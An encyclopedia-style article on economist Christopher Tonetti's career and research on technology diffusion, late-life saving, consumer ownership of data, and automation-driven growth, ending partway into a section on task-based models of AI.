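# Christopher Tonetti: career and research on growth, data and automation

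## Training, posts and coauthors

Christopher Tonetti is a macroeconomist and an associate professor of economics at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (GSB). He works on long-run economic growth and on household finance, mostly the saving, work and insurance of older people. In a 2020 article, he and Charles I. Jones, a growth theorist at the same school, studied who should control the data that consumers generate. The two have since turned to artificial intelligence. In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they study how much the automation of human tasks has contributed to growth, and what that history implies for the coming decades.

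Any number of firms can use the same idea, production method or dataset at the same time, yet many firms go without. In his growth papers, Tonetti studies what keeps firms from acquiring them, what would give firms a reason to try, and how much growth the economy loses in the meantime.

### Career

Tonetti took a BA in economics-mathematics at Columbia University in 2005 and then spent two years as an assistant economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to his Stanford GSB faculty profile, *Christopher Tonetti*. His earliest journal article, written with Leonardo Bartolini, Spence Hilton and Suresh Sundaresan, appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2011. The article is about the value of different classes of assets as collateral, with evidence from primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve.

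He earned his doctorate at New York University in 2013 with a dissertation on the subject that would occupy him for the next decade. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Christopher Tonetti* gives its title as *Essays on Technology Diffusion and Growth*. Technology diffusion is the spread of existing technologies from the firms that use them to firms that do not. His advisers were Thomas Sargent, who shared the 2011 Nobel memorial prize in economics, and Gianluca Violante. Violante had a hand in a model from 2000 in which inputs can both replace and complement one another, and Jones and Tonetti still cite it in the January 2026 draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

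Two of his diffusion papers were circulating by 2012, before he had the degree. Both came out in journals in 2014, when he was an assistant professor at Stanford GSB. The school promoted him to associate professor in 2017. He spent the 2018–19 academic year at Princeton as a Peter B. Kenen Fellow and visiting research scholar, and Stanford gave him tenure in September 2021.

Tonetti published most in the years just before tenure. He published five articles in 2020 and 2021, two in the *American Economic Review* and one each in *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. These dates are somewhat misleading because economics journals are slow to publish. The paper on trade and technology diffusion, published in January 2021, goes back to a 2013 conference version, according to EconPapers' bibliographic listing, *Details about Christopher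 Tonetti*.

Outside Stanford, his main affiliation is with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit through which many American economists circulate their working papers. He was a faculty research fellow there, the junior rank, from 2015 to 2022, and has since been a research associate in the program on economic fluctuations and growth. His page at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), *Christopher Tonetti*, lists the old title, but the business school's profile lists the later one. He is also a faculty fellow at SIEPR and a faculty affiliate of Stanford's King Center on Global Development.

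Tonetti was an associate editor of the *Review of Economic Dynamics* from 2020 to 2022 and has been an editor of the *Journal of Political Economy Macroeconomics* since 2022.

Most of his honors are one-year titles from the business school. He was GSB Trust Faculty Fellow in 2015–16, Fletcher Jones Faculty Scholar in 2017–18, John A. Gunn and Cynthia Fry Gunn Faculty Scholar in 2020–21 and Business School Trust Faculty Scholar in 2021–22. He was Botha-Chan Faculty Scholar in 2023–24 and again in 2025–26.

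### Coauthors

All eleven of Tonetti's research articles that Stanford GSB lists have at least one coauthor, and he mostly works with different people on different subjects.

Tonetti has written four articles on technology diffusion with Jesse Perla. The two wrote the first, *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth* (2014), alone. Jess Benhabib joined them on two papers that put imitation and innovation into the same model, and Michael Waugh joined them on one about how foreign trade changes firms' incentives to adopt better technology.

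The household papers come from a larger group. John Ameriks, Andrew Caplin and Matthew Shapiro appear on all four articles in this line, the latest of which came out in *The Review of Income and Wealth* in March 2026. Joseph Briggs is on two of them and Minjoon Lee on three. The group has studied the cost of long-term care as a reason to save, the willingness of older Americans to work if jobs were more flexible, and the risk that people in cognitive decline will not notice it in time to hand over their finances. Much of this work relies on asking people questions that ordinary economic data cannot answer. A 2024 working paper with Briggs, Caplin and Søren Leth-Petersen, listed on Tonetti's page on the bibliographic site IDEAS, takes a similar approach to another topic, using people's own expectations to estimate the effects of a choice.

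Jones, who holds the STANCO 25 chair in economics at Stanford GSB, was writing about AI some years before he and Tonetti wrote about it together. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the newest form of an automation process at least 200 years old, and they thank Tonetti, among others, for comments. Jones and Tonetti's first joint paper was on data. By July 2025 the published version had 127 citations on EconPapers, more than any other article by Tonetti. *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth* was second with 114.

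The two then circulated a draft of the automation paper in January 2026 and discussed it publicly on February 12 in the online seminar series Markus' Academy (*Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026). The NBER issued it as a working paper on November 23.

Jones alone wrote *AI and Our Economic Future* for the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In an author's note, which appears in the essay's Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had approached him about a job once the article was finished and in proof. He wrote that from June 30, 2026, he would be on leave from Stanford and the NBER and working as a paid Anthropic employee.

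Other economists have made similar moves. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reported for the *Washington Post* that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia. She added that some observers worry about how company backing affects research. Tonetti's Stanford profile lists no post at an AI company.

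The November working paper came out almost five months after Jones joined Anthropic, so one of its two authors then had a financial tie to a company whose product it is about. It isn't obvious which way that incentive would push. An AI company might like to hear that growth will soar, or it might prefer the public to hear that disruption will come slowly. But the January draft, which predates the job, already contained the argument that growth speeds up gradually. Jones wrote the essay alone, so its remarks, such as those on catastrophic risks from AI, are his views and shouldn't be credited to Tonetti.

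### Total factor productivity

Readers of Tonetti's growth papers need some textbook economics, beginning with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of capital and labor combined. A country may produce more this year than last simply because it used more machines and more hours of work. TFP growth is the part of output growth that these extra inputs do not explain.

Economists get at it by subtraction:

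TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labor's share of income × growth of labor)

Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, the capital stock by 4 percent and hours of work by 1 percent. Suppose a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers. Capital then accounts for a third of 4, or about 1.33 points of growth, and labor for two thirds of 1, or about 0.67. Together they account for 2 points, and the remaining point is TFP growth.

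The income shares serve as weights on the assumption that firms pay for each input what a little more of it would add to output. Under that assumption, if capital earns a third of income, 1 percent more capital adds about a third of 1 percent to output. Both the assumption and the weights are unreliable where firms have a lot of market power.

Nobody observes TFP directly, so the leftover 1 percent might come from a new invention, improvements in machines that the statistics missed, workers moving to better-run firms, or measurement error. Much of the research on growth is about identifying these sources. In their work on automation, Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into machines getting better at their tasks, people getting better at theirs, and a remainder that can include higher quality and changes in how well the economy allocates resources.

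TFP can also rise without any new invention. Suppose two farms have the same size, equipment and number of workers, but one uses a good method and harvests 100 tons of grain, while the other uses a poor one and harvests 50. If the second farm learns the good method, and learning it takes almost no resources, total output rises from 150 tons to 200 with no change in inputs. TFP rises by a third, entirely through diffusion. The dissertation, which was about firms copying one another, was therefore also about growth.

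The subtraction also has a known bias. In the example, capital grew by 4 percent, but some of that investment happened only because higher productivity had given people more income to invest. Growth accounting still attributes the resulting growth to capital. Over a long period when capital grows at the same rate as output, the full effect of TFP growth on output per worker is TFP growth divided by labor's share. One percent a year of TFP growth then raises output per worker by 1.5 percent a year. Jones puts growth in the United States at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. If that is income per person and the working share of the population is constant, it implies TFP growth of about 1.3 percent a year.

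### Nonrivalry

If TFP rises because of better methods and ideas, it matters that these are an unusual kind of input. A tractor is rival, because only one farmer can plow with it at a time, but its design is nonrival, meaning that many people or firms can use it at once without using it up. Factories in Ohio and Poland can build from the same drawings on the same day.

Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference in 1990. His reasoning starts from a thought experiment about copying. If a company builds a second tractor factory with the same machines, number of workers, and amounts of steel and land as the first, output should double. Economists say that production has constant returns to its rival inputs. The second factory can reuse the first one's design, so doubling the rival inputs and also improving the design must more than double output. Production therefore has increasing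 returns to rival and nonrival inputs taken together.

Suppose output is A × X, where A is the stock of ideas and X is all the rival inputs. If A is 1 and X is 100, output is 100. Doubling X raises output to 200, and doubling A as well raises it to 400, so doubling everything quadruples output. The exact figure depends on this simple formula, but doubling everything more than doubles output under any formula in which doubling the rival inputs doubles output and better ideas help at all.

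Ideas affect living standards differently from machines because people can share an idea without dividing it. A hundred tractors give a hundred farmers one each, or two hundred farmers half a tractor each, but one good design improves every tractor in either case. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas but on the number of machines per person. A bigger population, with more people looking for ideas, can make everyone better off. That doesn't guarantee steady growth, because Jones discusses evidence that new ideas in any given field get harder to find, in which case it takes more and more research to maintain the same growth rate.

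Increasing returns also cause a problem for competitive markets. Suppose a new tractor design costs $10 million to develop and each tractor then costs $50,000 to build. To break even, a company must charge $60,000 per tractor if it sells 1,000 and $50,100 if it sells 100,000. However many it sells, the break-even price stays above $50,000, but competition among firms that all have the design would push the price toward $50,000. At that price, no firm recovers the development cost. Romer's general point is that paying every rival input what it adds to output uses up all the revenue, leaving nothing to pay for the idea. Either some firm must be able to charge more than the cost of production, at least for a while, or the money for research must come from outside the market.

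Once the design exists, one more factory can use it without leaving less for anyone else, so society benefits most when it is used as widely as possible. But patents and trade secrets give inventors a reason to invent by keeping other factories out. An owner may refuse to share a nonrival design, and even where the law lets anyone copy a method, a firm may have to retrain its workers and replace its equipment before it can use the method. The research statement on Tonetti's Stanford GSB profile describes his recent work as a study of the incentives and barriers that govern the spread of nonrival inputs, including ideas and data.

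## Technology adoption by firms and saving in old age

### How technology spreads between firms

*Equilibrium Imitation and Growth* (Perla and Tonetti, 2014) presents a theory of growth in which firms copy better technologies from each other. Firms differ in productivity, and in each period a firm either produces with the technology it has or searches among those that other firms use. Searching takes time or money, and the technology a firm finds may not be much better than its own.

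Suppose four firms earn $1 million, $4 million, $5 million and $6 million a year. A firm can spend a year searching, during which it earns nothing, and then copy one of the producing firms at random. Each firm looks three years ahead and ignores interest. The weakest firm would earn $3 million by carrying on. If it searches, it can expect $5 million in each of the two remaining years, or $10 million in all, so it searches. The $4 million firm would earn $12 million by carrying on. If it searched, it would copy one of the two firms above it and could expect $11 million, so it keeps producing. The top two firms have even less reason to search.

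The least productive firms search because they give up the least income and have the most room to improve. Once the weakest firm has caught up, the four can expect to earn a combined $20 million a year instead of $16 million, without any new invention. In the full model, which has many firms, this catching up also helps the next searchers because the worst methods have dropped out of use. Firms that had chosen to keep producing now find it worth searching, so growth continues.

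It is slower than it could be, though. If the $4 million firm searched, it would expect to lose $1 million. But the weakest firm, searching in the same year, could then no longer end up with the $4 million method, so it would expect $5.5 million a year instead of $5 million, a gain of $1 million over two years. A firm that searched a year later would gain as much over its own first two years. The $4 million firm receives none of this, so it doesn't search, even though the firms as a group would gain overall if it did. Economists call such an unpaid benefit a positive externality. In principle, it is a reason to subsidize adoption.

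In this example, no firm can ever earn more than $6 million. Perla, Tonetti and Benhabib acknowledged the general problem in *The Growth Dynamics of Innovation, Diffusion, and the Technology Frontier* (2014), where they noted that growth must eventually stop if there is a best technology and nobody has new ideas. In *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation* (2021), they therefore let firms innovate as well as imitate. Innovation widens the distribution of productivity by moving leaders further ahead, while adoption narrows it by helping laggards catch up. In the long run, the economy grows at the rate of its fastest innovators.

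When lagging firms catch up, the level of output changes, but long-run growth changes only if the incentive to innovate does. Catching up can change that incentive if inventors license their technologies, because adopters then pay them. The option to copy later can also change it, by affecting how much a firm gains from innovating now. In *Catch-up and Fall-back through Innovation and Imitation*, Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2014) used a related model to show why some countries might choose to stay behind. Imitation is more productive the further a country is from the frontier, so an imitator can do best by staying a constant distance behind the innovators.

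*Equilibrium Technology Diffusion, Trade, and Growth* (Perla, Tonetti and Waugh, 2021) models how foreign trade changes firms' incentive to adopt better technology. Cheaper trade raises the profits of the most productive firms, which export, while competition from imports cuts the profits of domestic laggards. Growth in the model depends on the ratio of the average firm's profit to the least profitable firm's profit. If trade moves these from $5 million and $1 million to $5.5 million and $0.8 million, the ratio rises from 5 to almost 7. A laggard then gives up less profit by searching for better technology and can expect to gain more, so it adopts sooner. Firms in the model copy only other firms in their own country, so trade speeds up growth even if it brings in no foreign know-how.

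When Perla and colleagues quantified the model, they found large welfare gains from trade, because adoption was inefficiently slow beforehand. By contrast, the economists Buera and Oberfield note that standard static trade models imply relatively small gains from openness, too small to account for growth miracles such as South Korea's. A static model can only produce a one-time rise in income, but faster growth compounds. For example, if cheaper trade raised income by 2 percent once, the gain would still be 2 percent thirty years later, but if it added 0.2 percentage points to growth every year, the gain by then would be about 6 percent and still rising.

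The welfare result is less secure than the growth result. In an earlier draft with the same title, Perla, Tonetti and Waugh (2015) also found large increases in growth, but the effects on welfare were muted because consumers lost some product variety and labor moved out of production. Both versions derive their results from a model, so neither is direct evidence that any particular trade agreement raised growth.

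### Why older people keep their savings

Many older Americans spend their savings far more slowly than the simplest economic theory of saving predicts, in which people build up wealth while they work and run it down in retirement. They may fear outliving their money, want to leave some to their children, or worry about the cost of long-term care, which means help with everyday activities such as bathing, eating and dressing. The worry about long-term care is reasonable, because between a third and a half of older Americans will spend time in a nursing home, and a private room averaged about $92,000 a year in 2016.

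It is hard to tell from people's wealth whether they are saving for care or for bequests, because the same dollar can pay for a nurse or go to an heir. In *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020), including Tonetti, found that their wealth data fit equally well whether people cared a lot about bequests and less about spending on care, or the reverse. They therefore asked people about these motives directly.

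Their respondents came from the Vanguard Research Initiative, a survey of about 9,000 clients of the investment company Vanguard. Vanguard supported the data collection and employs Ameriks. Members of the survey are at least 55, hold at least $10,000 at Vanguard and have registered with it online. The 2020 paper's model does not include spouses, so the paper uses only the 1,241 single people who answered all the mandatory questions.

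The people in the Vanguard sample are much richer than most Americans their age, with median financial wealth of $527,600. In the Health and Retirement Study, a large national survey of older Americans, the median for single people was $178,000, even after the team excluded anyone without internet access or with less than $10,000 in financial assets. Ameriks and colleagues argue that people with almost no savings don't face the choice they want to study, since they could never pay for private care. They also checked the estimated model against wealth in the national survey, and it fitted broadly well. Within the Vanguard sample, the model matched the wealth of the poorest tenth almost exactly, although the team had not fitted it to them, but it underpredicted wealth at the 90th percentile by 10 to 15 percent. These checks give decent support for applying the results to roughly the wealthier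 half of older Americans, but much weaker support for applying them to anyone else.

#### A strategic survey question

Strategic survey questions ask what people would choose in a fully specified hypothetical situation. In one, respondents imagine that they are 80 years old, live alone, rent a home and have a 25 percent chance of needing help with everyday activities for the whole of next year. They have $100,000 to divide between two plans. Plan C pays $4 for every dollar put in, but only if they need help. Plan D pays $1 for every dollar put in, but only if they don't.

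To exclude other considerations, the rules say that there is no public care and no other money, insurance covers all medical bills, and the respondent can't save what is left over or give it away. Respondents answered comprehension questions about the scenario, then chose a split with an on-screen slider. The slider had no starting position, so that it wouldn't suggest an answer.

Most people put between $30,000 and $50,000 into Plan C, which would give them $120,000 to $200,000 to spend if they needed care and $50,000 to $70,000 if they stayed well. Someone who valued a dollar equally in both situations, and was as averse to risk as the team's estimates imply, would put in about $21,000 and have roughly $80,000 to spend either way. Most respondents evidently thought that money would matter more to them if they needed care.

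Another question measured the wish to leave money to heirs. Respondents imagined that they had one year to live and would need help throughout it, and they divided a sum between their own spending and a bequest. Many kept almost all of the money for themselves when the sum was $100,000, and many left nothing even when it was $200,000. Real bequests are a less precise measure of this wish because they include money that people had saved for care and never used.

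#### How much long-term care matters

Ameriks and colleagues combined the survey answers with data on wealth at different ages to estimate what people want. Their formula for the value of spending c in a year of needing care is:

value = θ^(−γ) × (c + κ)^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here γ measures aversion to risk. A negative κ means that care is a necessity, on which a person must spend a minimum amount before anything else. A θ below one makes each additional dollar more valuable. For ordinary spending in good health, θ is one and κ is zero.

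The team estimated γ at 5.27, θ at 0.67 and κ at about −$37,000. At these values, a person who spends $40,000 a year in good health would want about $97,000 in a year of needing care, if a dollar cost the same in both situations. The estimate of θ is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.37, so the data don't rule out a value of one. Even if θ were one, the minimum implied by κ would raise desired spending to about $77,000. For bequests, the estimated κ is positive, which makes them a luxury that people consider only once they have enough for other things.

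To see how much each motive adds to saving, the team removed one motive at a time from the model and looked at how much money people left when they died.

| Version of the model | Average bequest | Median bequest | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | $505,000 | $455,000 | $1,024,000 |
| No wish to leave a bequest | $336,000 | $158,000 | $891,000 |
| Spending in care valued like ordinary spending | $302,000 | $200,000 | $677,000 |
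| Both changes together | $235,000 | $74,000 | $638,000 |

In the model, people with no wish to leave a bequest still leave two thirds as much on average. Most of what heirs receive is therefore money that people kept in case they lived long or needed care. Removing the special value of care reduces the average bequest by 40 percent, slightly more than removing the bequest motive does. Ameriks and colleagues call the two motives roughly equal in importance. They caution that the two effects can't simply be added together, because saving more than they need for care is less of a waste to people who are happy to leave the money behind.

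The balance also varies with wealth. In the model, as under Medicaid, the government pays for care only once people have used up their own money. Someone with little wealth may reasonably decide to spend it while healthy and rely on public care later, so the fear of care costs has the most effect on people who could afford private care if they saved.

#### Do people do what they say?

Someone who moves a slider toward care in a hypothetical question might not actually save for it. The team tested this by estimating the model twice more, once from wealth alone and once from the survey answers alone. Both sets of estimates imply that an extra dollar is worth more to a person in care than as a bequest. But the estimates from wealth are very imprecise, and those from the survey answers predict too much saving among people at the 25th percentile of wealth and too little among those at the 75th.

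Few people buy long-term care insurance. If older people valued money for care as much as the Vanguard respondents said they did, one would expect more of them to buy it. Lockwood (2018) and Koijen, Van Nieuwerburgh and Yogo (2016) fitted their models to this behavior and concluded that people care more about bequests and less about spending when ill.

Tonetti's team studied this problem in *Late-in-Life Risks and the Under-Insurance Puzzle* (Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues, 2016), asking whether demand is low because people lack interest or because the products are poor. They argue that the policies on sale are much worse than the ideal insurance in their surveys, and that there is substantial unmet demand for something better. This could well be right, but part of the evidence is what people said they would buy, so it won't persuade someone who distrusts hypothetical answers.

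The model also treats care at home and care in an institution as the same condition. *At Home versus in a Nursing Home*, a later study that uses strategic survey questions, reports that people value extra money significantly more when they receive care at home. A single figure for the value of spending in care may therefore hide a large difference between people who expect to stay at home and people who expect to move to an institution.

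#### Work, cognitive decline and expectations

The group used the same kind of question to study retirement in *Older Americans Would Work Longer If Jobs Were Flexible* (2020). Many retired people said they would return to work, especially if they could choose their hours, which suggests that a shortage of suitable jobs keeps some of them out of work. In 2018, Stanford GSB publicized research with the claim that 40 percent of American retirees would prefer to be working. A figure from Vanguard clients would be an unreliable guide to retirees in general, who have less money and often had different kinds of jobs.

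In *Cognitive Decline, Limited Awareness, Imperfect Agency, and Financial Well-Being* (2023), Ameriks, Caplin, Lee, Shapiro and Tonetti surveyed older investors about cognitive decline. The investors regarded unnoticed decline, which can lead them to hand over control too late, as a serious threat to their finances. According to Stanford GSB's summary, they also want to oversee their money for as long as possible, which makes it hard to choose when to hand over control.

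The 2024 working paper on people's expectations goes further with survey answers, using them to estimate the effect of a choice even for people who never make it.

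## Who should control data

In Tonetti's papers on technology diffusion, a firm can get a better method if it is willing to spend resources searching for one. A rival's data are harder to get because the rival can refuse to share them. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) studied the economic losses from such refusals and whether consumers would be better owners of data than firms. They concluded that the economy could come close to its best possible outcome if consumers owned their data and could sell them to many firms.

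### Data and ideas

Jones and Tonetti's 2019 working paper of the same title divides nonrival information into ideas and data. An idea is a set of instructions for making something, and data are all other nonrival information. For self-driving cars, the data include sensor readings and records of what expert drivers did. Engineers fit a statistical model to those records to produce the driving software, which is an idea.

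Ideas tend to leak out of firms because engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Data are easier to keep private because a firm can encrypt them. Machine learning methods are therefore public, while Tesla and Waymo each train similar software on only their own driving records, even though both systems could learn from all the records. Hospitals also limit what their software can learn when they train it to detect skin cancer using only their own patients' images.

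### The gain from pooling

In the model, every unit of a product that people consume creates one unit of data, at no extra cost. Data make firms more productive and, being nonrival, can serve every firm at once. A firm's output is:

Y = D^η × L

Here L is the number of workers, D is the amount of data the firm uses, and η (eta) measures how much data matter. One percent more data raises output by about η percent. The amount of data is:

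D = [αx + (1 − α)sN] × Y

N is the number of firms, which are all alike. The firm uses a share x of the data on its own customers and a share s of every other firm's data, and α is the weight on its own data. Y appears again because selling more creates more data. That in turn raises output, so the two equations together give:

Y = [αx + (1 − α)sN]^(η/(1 − η)) × L^(1/(1 − η))

Suppose there are ten firms, α is one half and η is 0.06. If each firm uses all of its own data and none from other firms, the term in brackets is 0.5. If they pool all their data, the term is 0.5 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.5, eleven times as much. Output then rises by about 17 percent with the same workers. With a hundred firms of the same size, pooling would raise output by 34 percent. The gain depends heavily on how many firms have data that are useful to the others.

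Jones and Tonetti base the value of 0.06 on what they call a casual guess that data account for no more than 5 percent of GDP. They also looked at image-recognition software, whose error rate fell by 5 or 6 percent on average each time the number of training images doubled. But they had no way to convert error rates into productivity, so they relied on the guess and also tried values of 0.03 and 0.12.

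### Why firms hoard data

The argument for consumer ownership has several steps:

1. Society gains when many firms use the same data.
2. A firm that sells data to its rivals is more likely to lose its business to one of them. This is creative destruction, the replacement of an existing firm by a rival with a better product or method.
3. The firm's shareholders lose when this happens, but society doesn't lose the product, because the new firm makes it instead.
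4. A firm that owns data therefore sells too little of them.
5. The same firm uses all the data on its own customers, because their loss of privacy costs it nothing.
6. Consumers do care about their privacy, but they don't care which firm survives. If they owned the data, they would keep some private and sell the rest widely.

Presenting the research at an Atlanta Fed conference, Tonetti (2019) illustrated the point about consumers with car buyers, who care about a car's quality and price but not the name of the company that sells it.

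A firm that could lose customers by misusing their data has some reason not to. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that consumers might buy more from firms that respect their privacy, but they left this effect out to keep the algebra simple. The claim that a firm loses nothing when consumers lose privacy is therefore too strong as a description of real markets.

Consumers will sell their data to many firms only if they can't sign exclusive deals. Tesla would like to pay its customers never to sell their data to Waymo, and at the right price they would accept, so firms would hoard data again. Jones and Tonetti assume that such deals are impossible, either because the law forbids them or because consumers can't credibly promise to keep them. A law that gave consumers ownership of their data but allowed exclusive contracts might therefore achieve very little.

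### Comparing the owners

Jones and Tonetti compare three arrangements with the choices of a benevolent planner who weighs output against privacy. In their main example, having all their data shared with every firm is as bad for people as losing 10 percent of their consumption. A firm that sells all its data loses its business at a rate of 20 percent a year. The table gives the working paper's results. A welfare figure of 90 would mean that people are as well off as they would be under the optimal arrangement with 10 percent less consumption.

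| Arrangement | Own customers' data the firm uses | Data sold to other firms | Consumption (optimum = 100) | Annual growth | Welfare (optimum = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 56% | 56% | 100 | 0.79% | 100 |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 49% | 99 | 0.79% | 99.5 |
| Firms own data | 100% | 13% | 90 | 0.79% | 92.5 |
| Ban on data sales | 100% | 0% | 49 | 0.67% | 39.6 |

Consumers sell slightly less data than the planner would like because firms' market power makes the price too low. In the online appendix, Jones and Tonetti show that subsidizing both firms' revenue and the creation of new firms would eliminate this shortfall.

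The result for firm ownership depends mostly on how much firms fear creative destruction. If selling all its data raised a firm's annual risk of creative destruction by 1 percentage point instead of 20, the model's formula implies that the firm would sell about 57 percent of it, almost exactly the optimal amount. If the risk were even lower, firms would sell too much. Jones and Tonetti tried a wide range of values for this risk and for the harm from lost privacy. Consumer ownership was 3 to 8 percent better than firm ownership on average, depending on η, and never more than 0.7 percent worse. The ranking is fairly robust within the model, but the size of the gap depends on a risk that they assumed rather than measured.

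By the model's measure, people have more privacy when firms own the data than when consumers do, because firms sell so little of it. The measure counts only sales to other firms, since the privacy cost of a firm using its own customers' data shrinks to nothing as the number of firms grows. Relative to the optimum, the extra privacy is worth about 3 percent of consumption under firm ownership and 0.8 percent under consumer ownership. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2020), Tonetti described a "win-win" in which consumers protect their privacy and firms still make wide use of data. In the main example, though, consumers gain mostly by selling some of their privacy at a price they accept.

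The 60 percent loss from a ban is hard to take literally because the example assumes roughly 100,000 firms, with every firm's data equally useful to all the others. With only ten firms, the same formula implies that going from 56 percent sharing to none would reduce output by about 11 percent. Jones and Tonetti note that the difference in growth would also disappear if each firm sold data to just ten others. They also say that the model fits a single industry, such as radiology, better than the whole economy. The model gives good reason to think that a ban would reduce consumption substantially, but not by more than half.

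### When one person's data reveal another's

In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumers are identical, and each decides how much of their own privacy to give up. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when people differ and one person's data also reveal information about others.

Suppose Ann and Beth have nearly identical tastes, and knowing either woman's tastes is worth $1 to a platform. Ann values her privacy at 50 cents, so she is willing to sell her data. Beth values hers at $3 and would refuse, but the platform can already infer almost everything about her from Ann's data. With almost no privacy left to protect, Beth will sell for next to nothing. The platform can then infer Ann's tastes from Beth's data, so Ann can't charge much either. The platform gets $2 worth of information almost for free, and the two women lose privacy they value at $3.50.

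Both users own their data and nobody forces them to sell, yet they and the platform, combined, would be better off without a data market. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't fix this and can make it worse. This is a serious problem for the claim that consumers balance privacy and income properly, and it can't appear in Jones and Tonetti's model.

They could still reply that firm ownership doesn't solve the problem either, since firms ignore privacy altogether, and that some valuable data, such as recordings of road conditions, reveal little about anyone. The two approaches are also partly compatible. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a mediator transform each person's data before the sale to remove what the data reveal about others. In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumers already sell through an intermediary, which could transform the data in this way.

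In Jones and Tonetti's model, free entry keeps the data intermediary's profits at zero. But Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2022), in *The economics of social data*, find that an intermediary can buy data cheaply when each person's data help predict what others will do. As the number of consumers grows, the intermediary captures the whole value of the information. Consumers might then earn almost nothing from the data they own.

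Firms can also use data against the people who supplied it. In *The Macroeconomics of Data*, Asriyan and Kohlhas (2025) model firms that use information both to allocate resources better and to charge customers different prices. They find that better data processing has ambiguous effects. Jones and Tonetti deliberately left out price discrimination and insurers' refusal to cover people with high health risks, and they say their paper isn't a complete account of the pros and cons of sharing data.

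### Whether more data keep helping

In Jones and Tonetti's formula, each doubling of data raises output by the same percentage, however much data a firm already has. Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp, who have developed a rival model of the data economy since 2019, treat data as information that reduces forecasting errors. Those errors can't fall below zero, so the benefit of more data eventually runs out. Jones and Tonetti reply that wide use of data would probably still raise the level of output. That is plausible, but if the benefit does run out, it would be much harder to defend the claim that sharing permanently speeds up growth, and a ban on sharing would do less harm.

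The evidence they cite is mixed. In Google's image-recognition data, accuracy was still improving steadily at 300 million images. However, a study of Amazon's sales forecasts found that a longer history of a product improved its forecasts, but data on more products in the same category didn't help much. Pooling is about learning from other firms' products, so the Amazon result suggests that not all data are equally useful. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* also objects that the paper's conclusions depend on how it defines data and rivalry.

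Later models treat data in more detail. Jones and Tonetti assume that data lose all their value after one period. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's *A Model of the Data Economy* (2026), firms store data, which lose value gradually. Their model can also explain why many apps are free. In *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021), data contribute to new products in later periods, a benefit of sharing that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out.

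In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model data as specific to tasks, with some spillovers between them. The economy in their model is generally inefficient, and a planner would change which kinds of data it accumulates. Deciding who owns data might not be enough to correct this, because an economy can share its data widely and still collect too much of the wrong kind.

### Selling data in practice

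In the model, consumers sell their data without effort. Their income from data is just under 5 percent of GDP, or about $2,400 a year for a household that spends $50,000. But the household buys from about 95,000 firms, so it earns roughly two and a half cents a year from its data on each product. Almost any cost of negotiating a sale would exceed that. Higher prices also partly offset the income, because firms charge more for their products when customers can sell the data. In their column *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti accept that Teslas would cost more.

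If selling data is too much trouble, consumer ownership could be worse than firm ownership. Jones and Tonetti point out that a law that merely lets people opt out of data sales could have much the same effect as a ban, because consumers would protect their privacy and have no income from their data to weigh against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this concern to India, where the data protection law lets people control their personal data through consent. It interprets the country's Account Aggregator framework as an attempt to make selling easy enough for consumer ownership to bring benefits.

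Tonetti has been cautious about how to put the idea into practice. In the 2019 column, he listed technology, legal frameworks and market design as unsolved difficulties. The column mentions several privacy laws and proposals, including Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, without endorsing any. In the 2020 interview, he said that laws like those two rightly address serious concerns but can do unintended harm. He objected most clearly to a hypothetical law that would let firms own data but not sell or share them, saying it would protect privacy "in a really costly way".

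Other researchers have used the paper to argue for wider sharing of particular kinds of data. *Data for Inclusion* (2025) uses it to argue for sharing credit data, since records of repaid loans can help lenders judge borrowers. Jones and Tonetti had cited credit bureaus as institutions that already spread data among many firms.

Their argument applies less neatly to the data that train generative AI. The model assumes that data are a by-product of consumption. This is true of records of how people use a chatbot, but people have to spend time and money producing books and news articles. Wide use of existing text has the same advantage as wide use of driving records, but authors and publishers may produce less if they can't charge for its use. Tonetti raised a version of this problem in 2019, when he listed how property rights affect the incentive to collect and create data among the open questions.

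## Automation, AI and the speed of growth

Better data and software help a firm with only some of its tasks. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti study what happens to growth when machines improve quickly at some tasks while people, who improve slowly, still do the rest. They find that automation accounts for most US productivity growth since 1950, and that AI could eventually cause a growth explosion, in which growth speeds up until income in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. This would take decades even if every machine improved as fast as computers have.

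The numbers depend on the version. Jones and Tonetti called their January 2026 draft very preliminary and warned again in the March draft that the numbers might change.

### Weak links

The paper uses a task-based model, in which the economy makes its output from many tasks and either people or machines do each one. In simplified form, output is:

Y = Z × (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, αᵢ is the task's weight, and Z captures other sources of productivity, such as better quality. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below one, every task is essential, but a machine can still fully replace a person within a single task.

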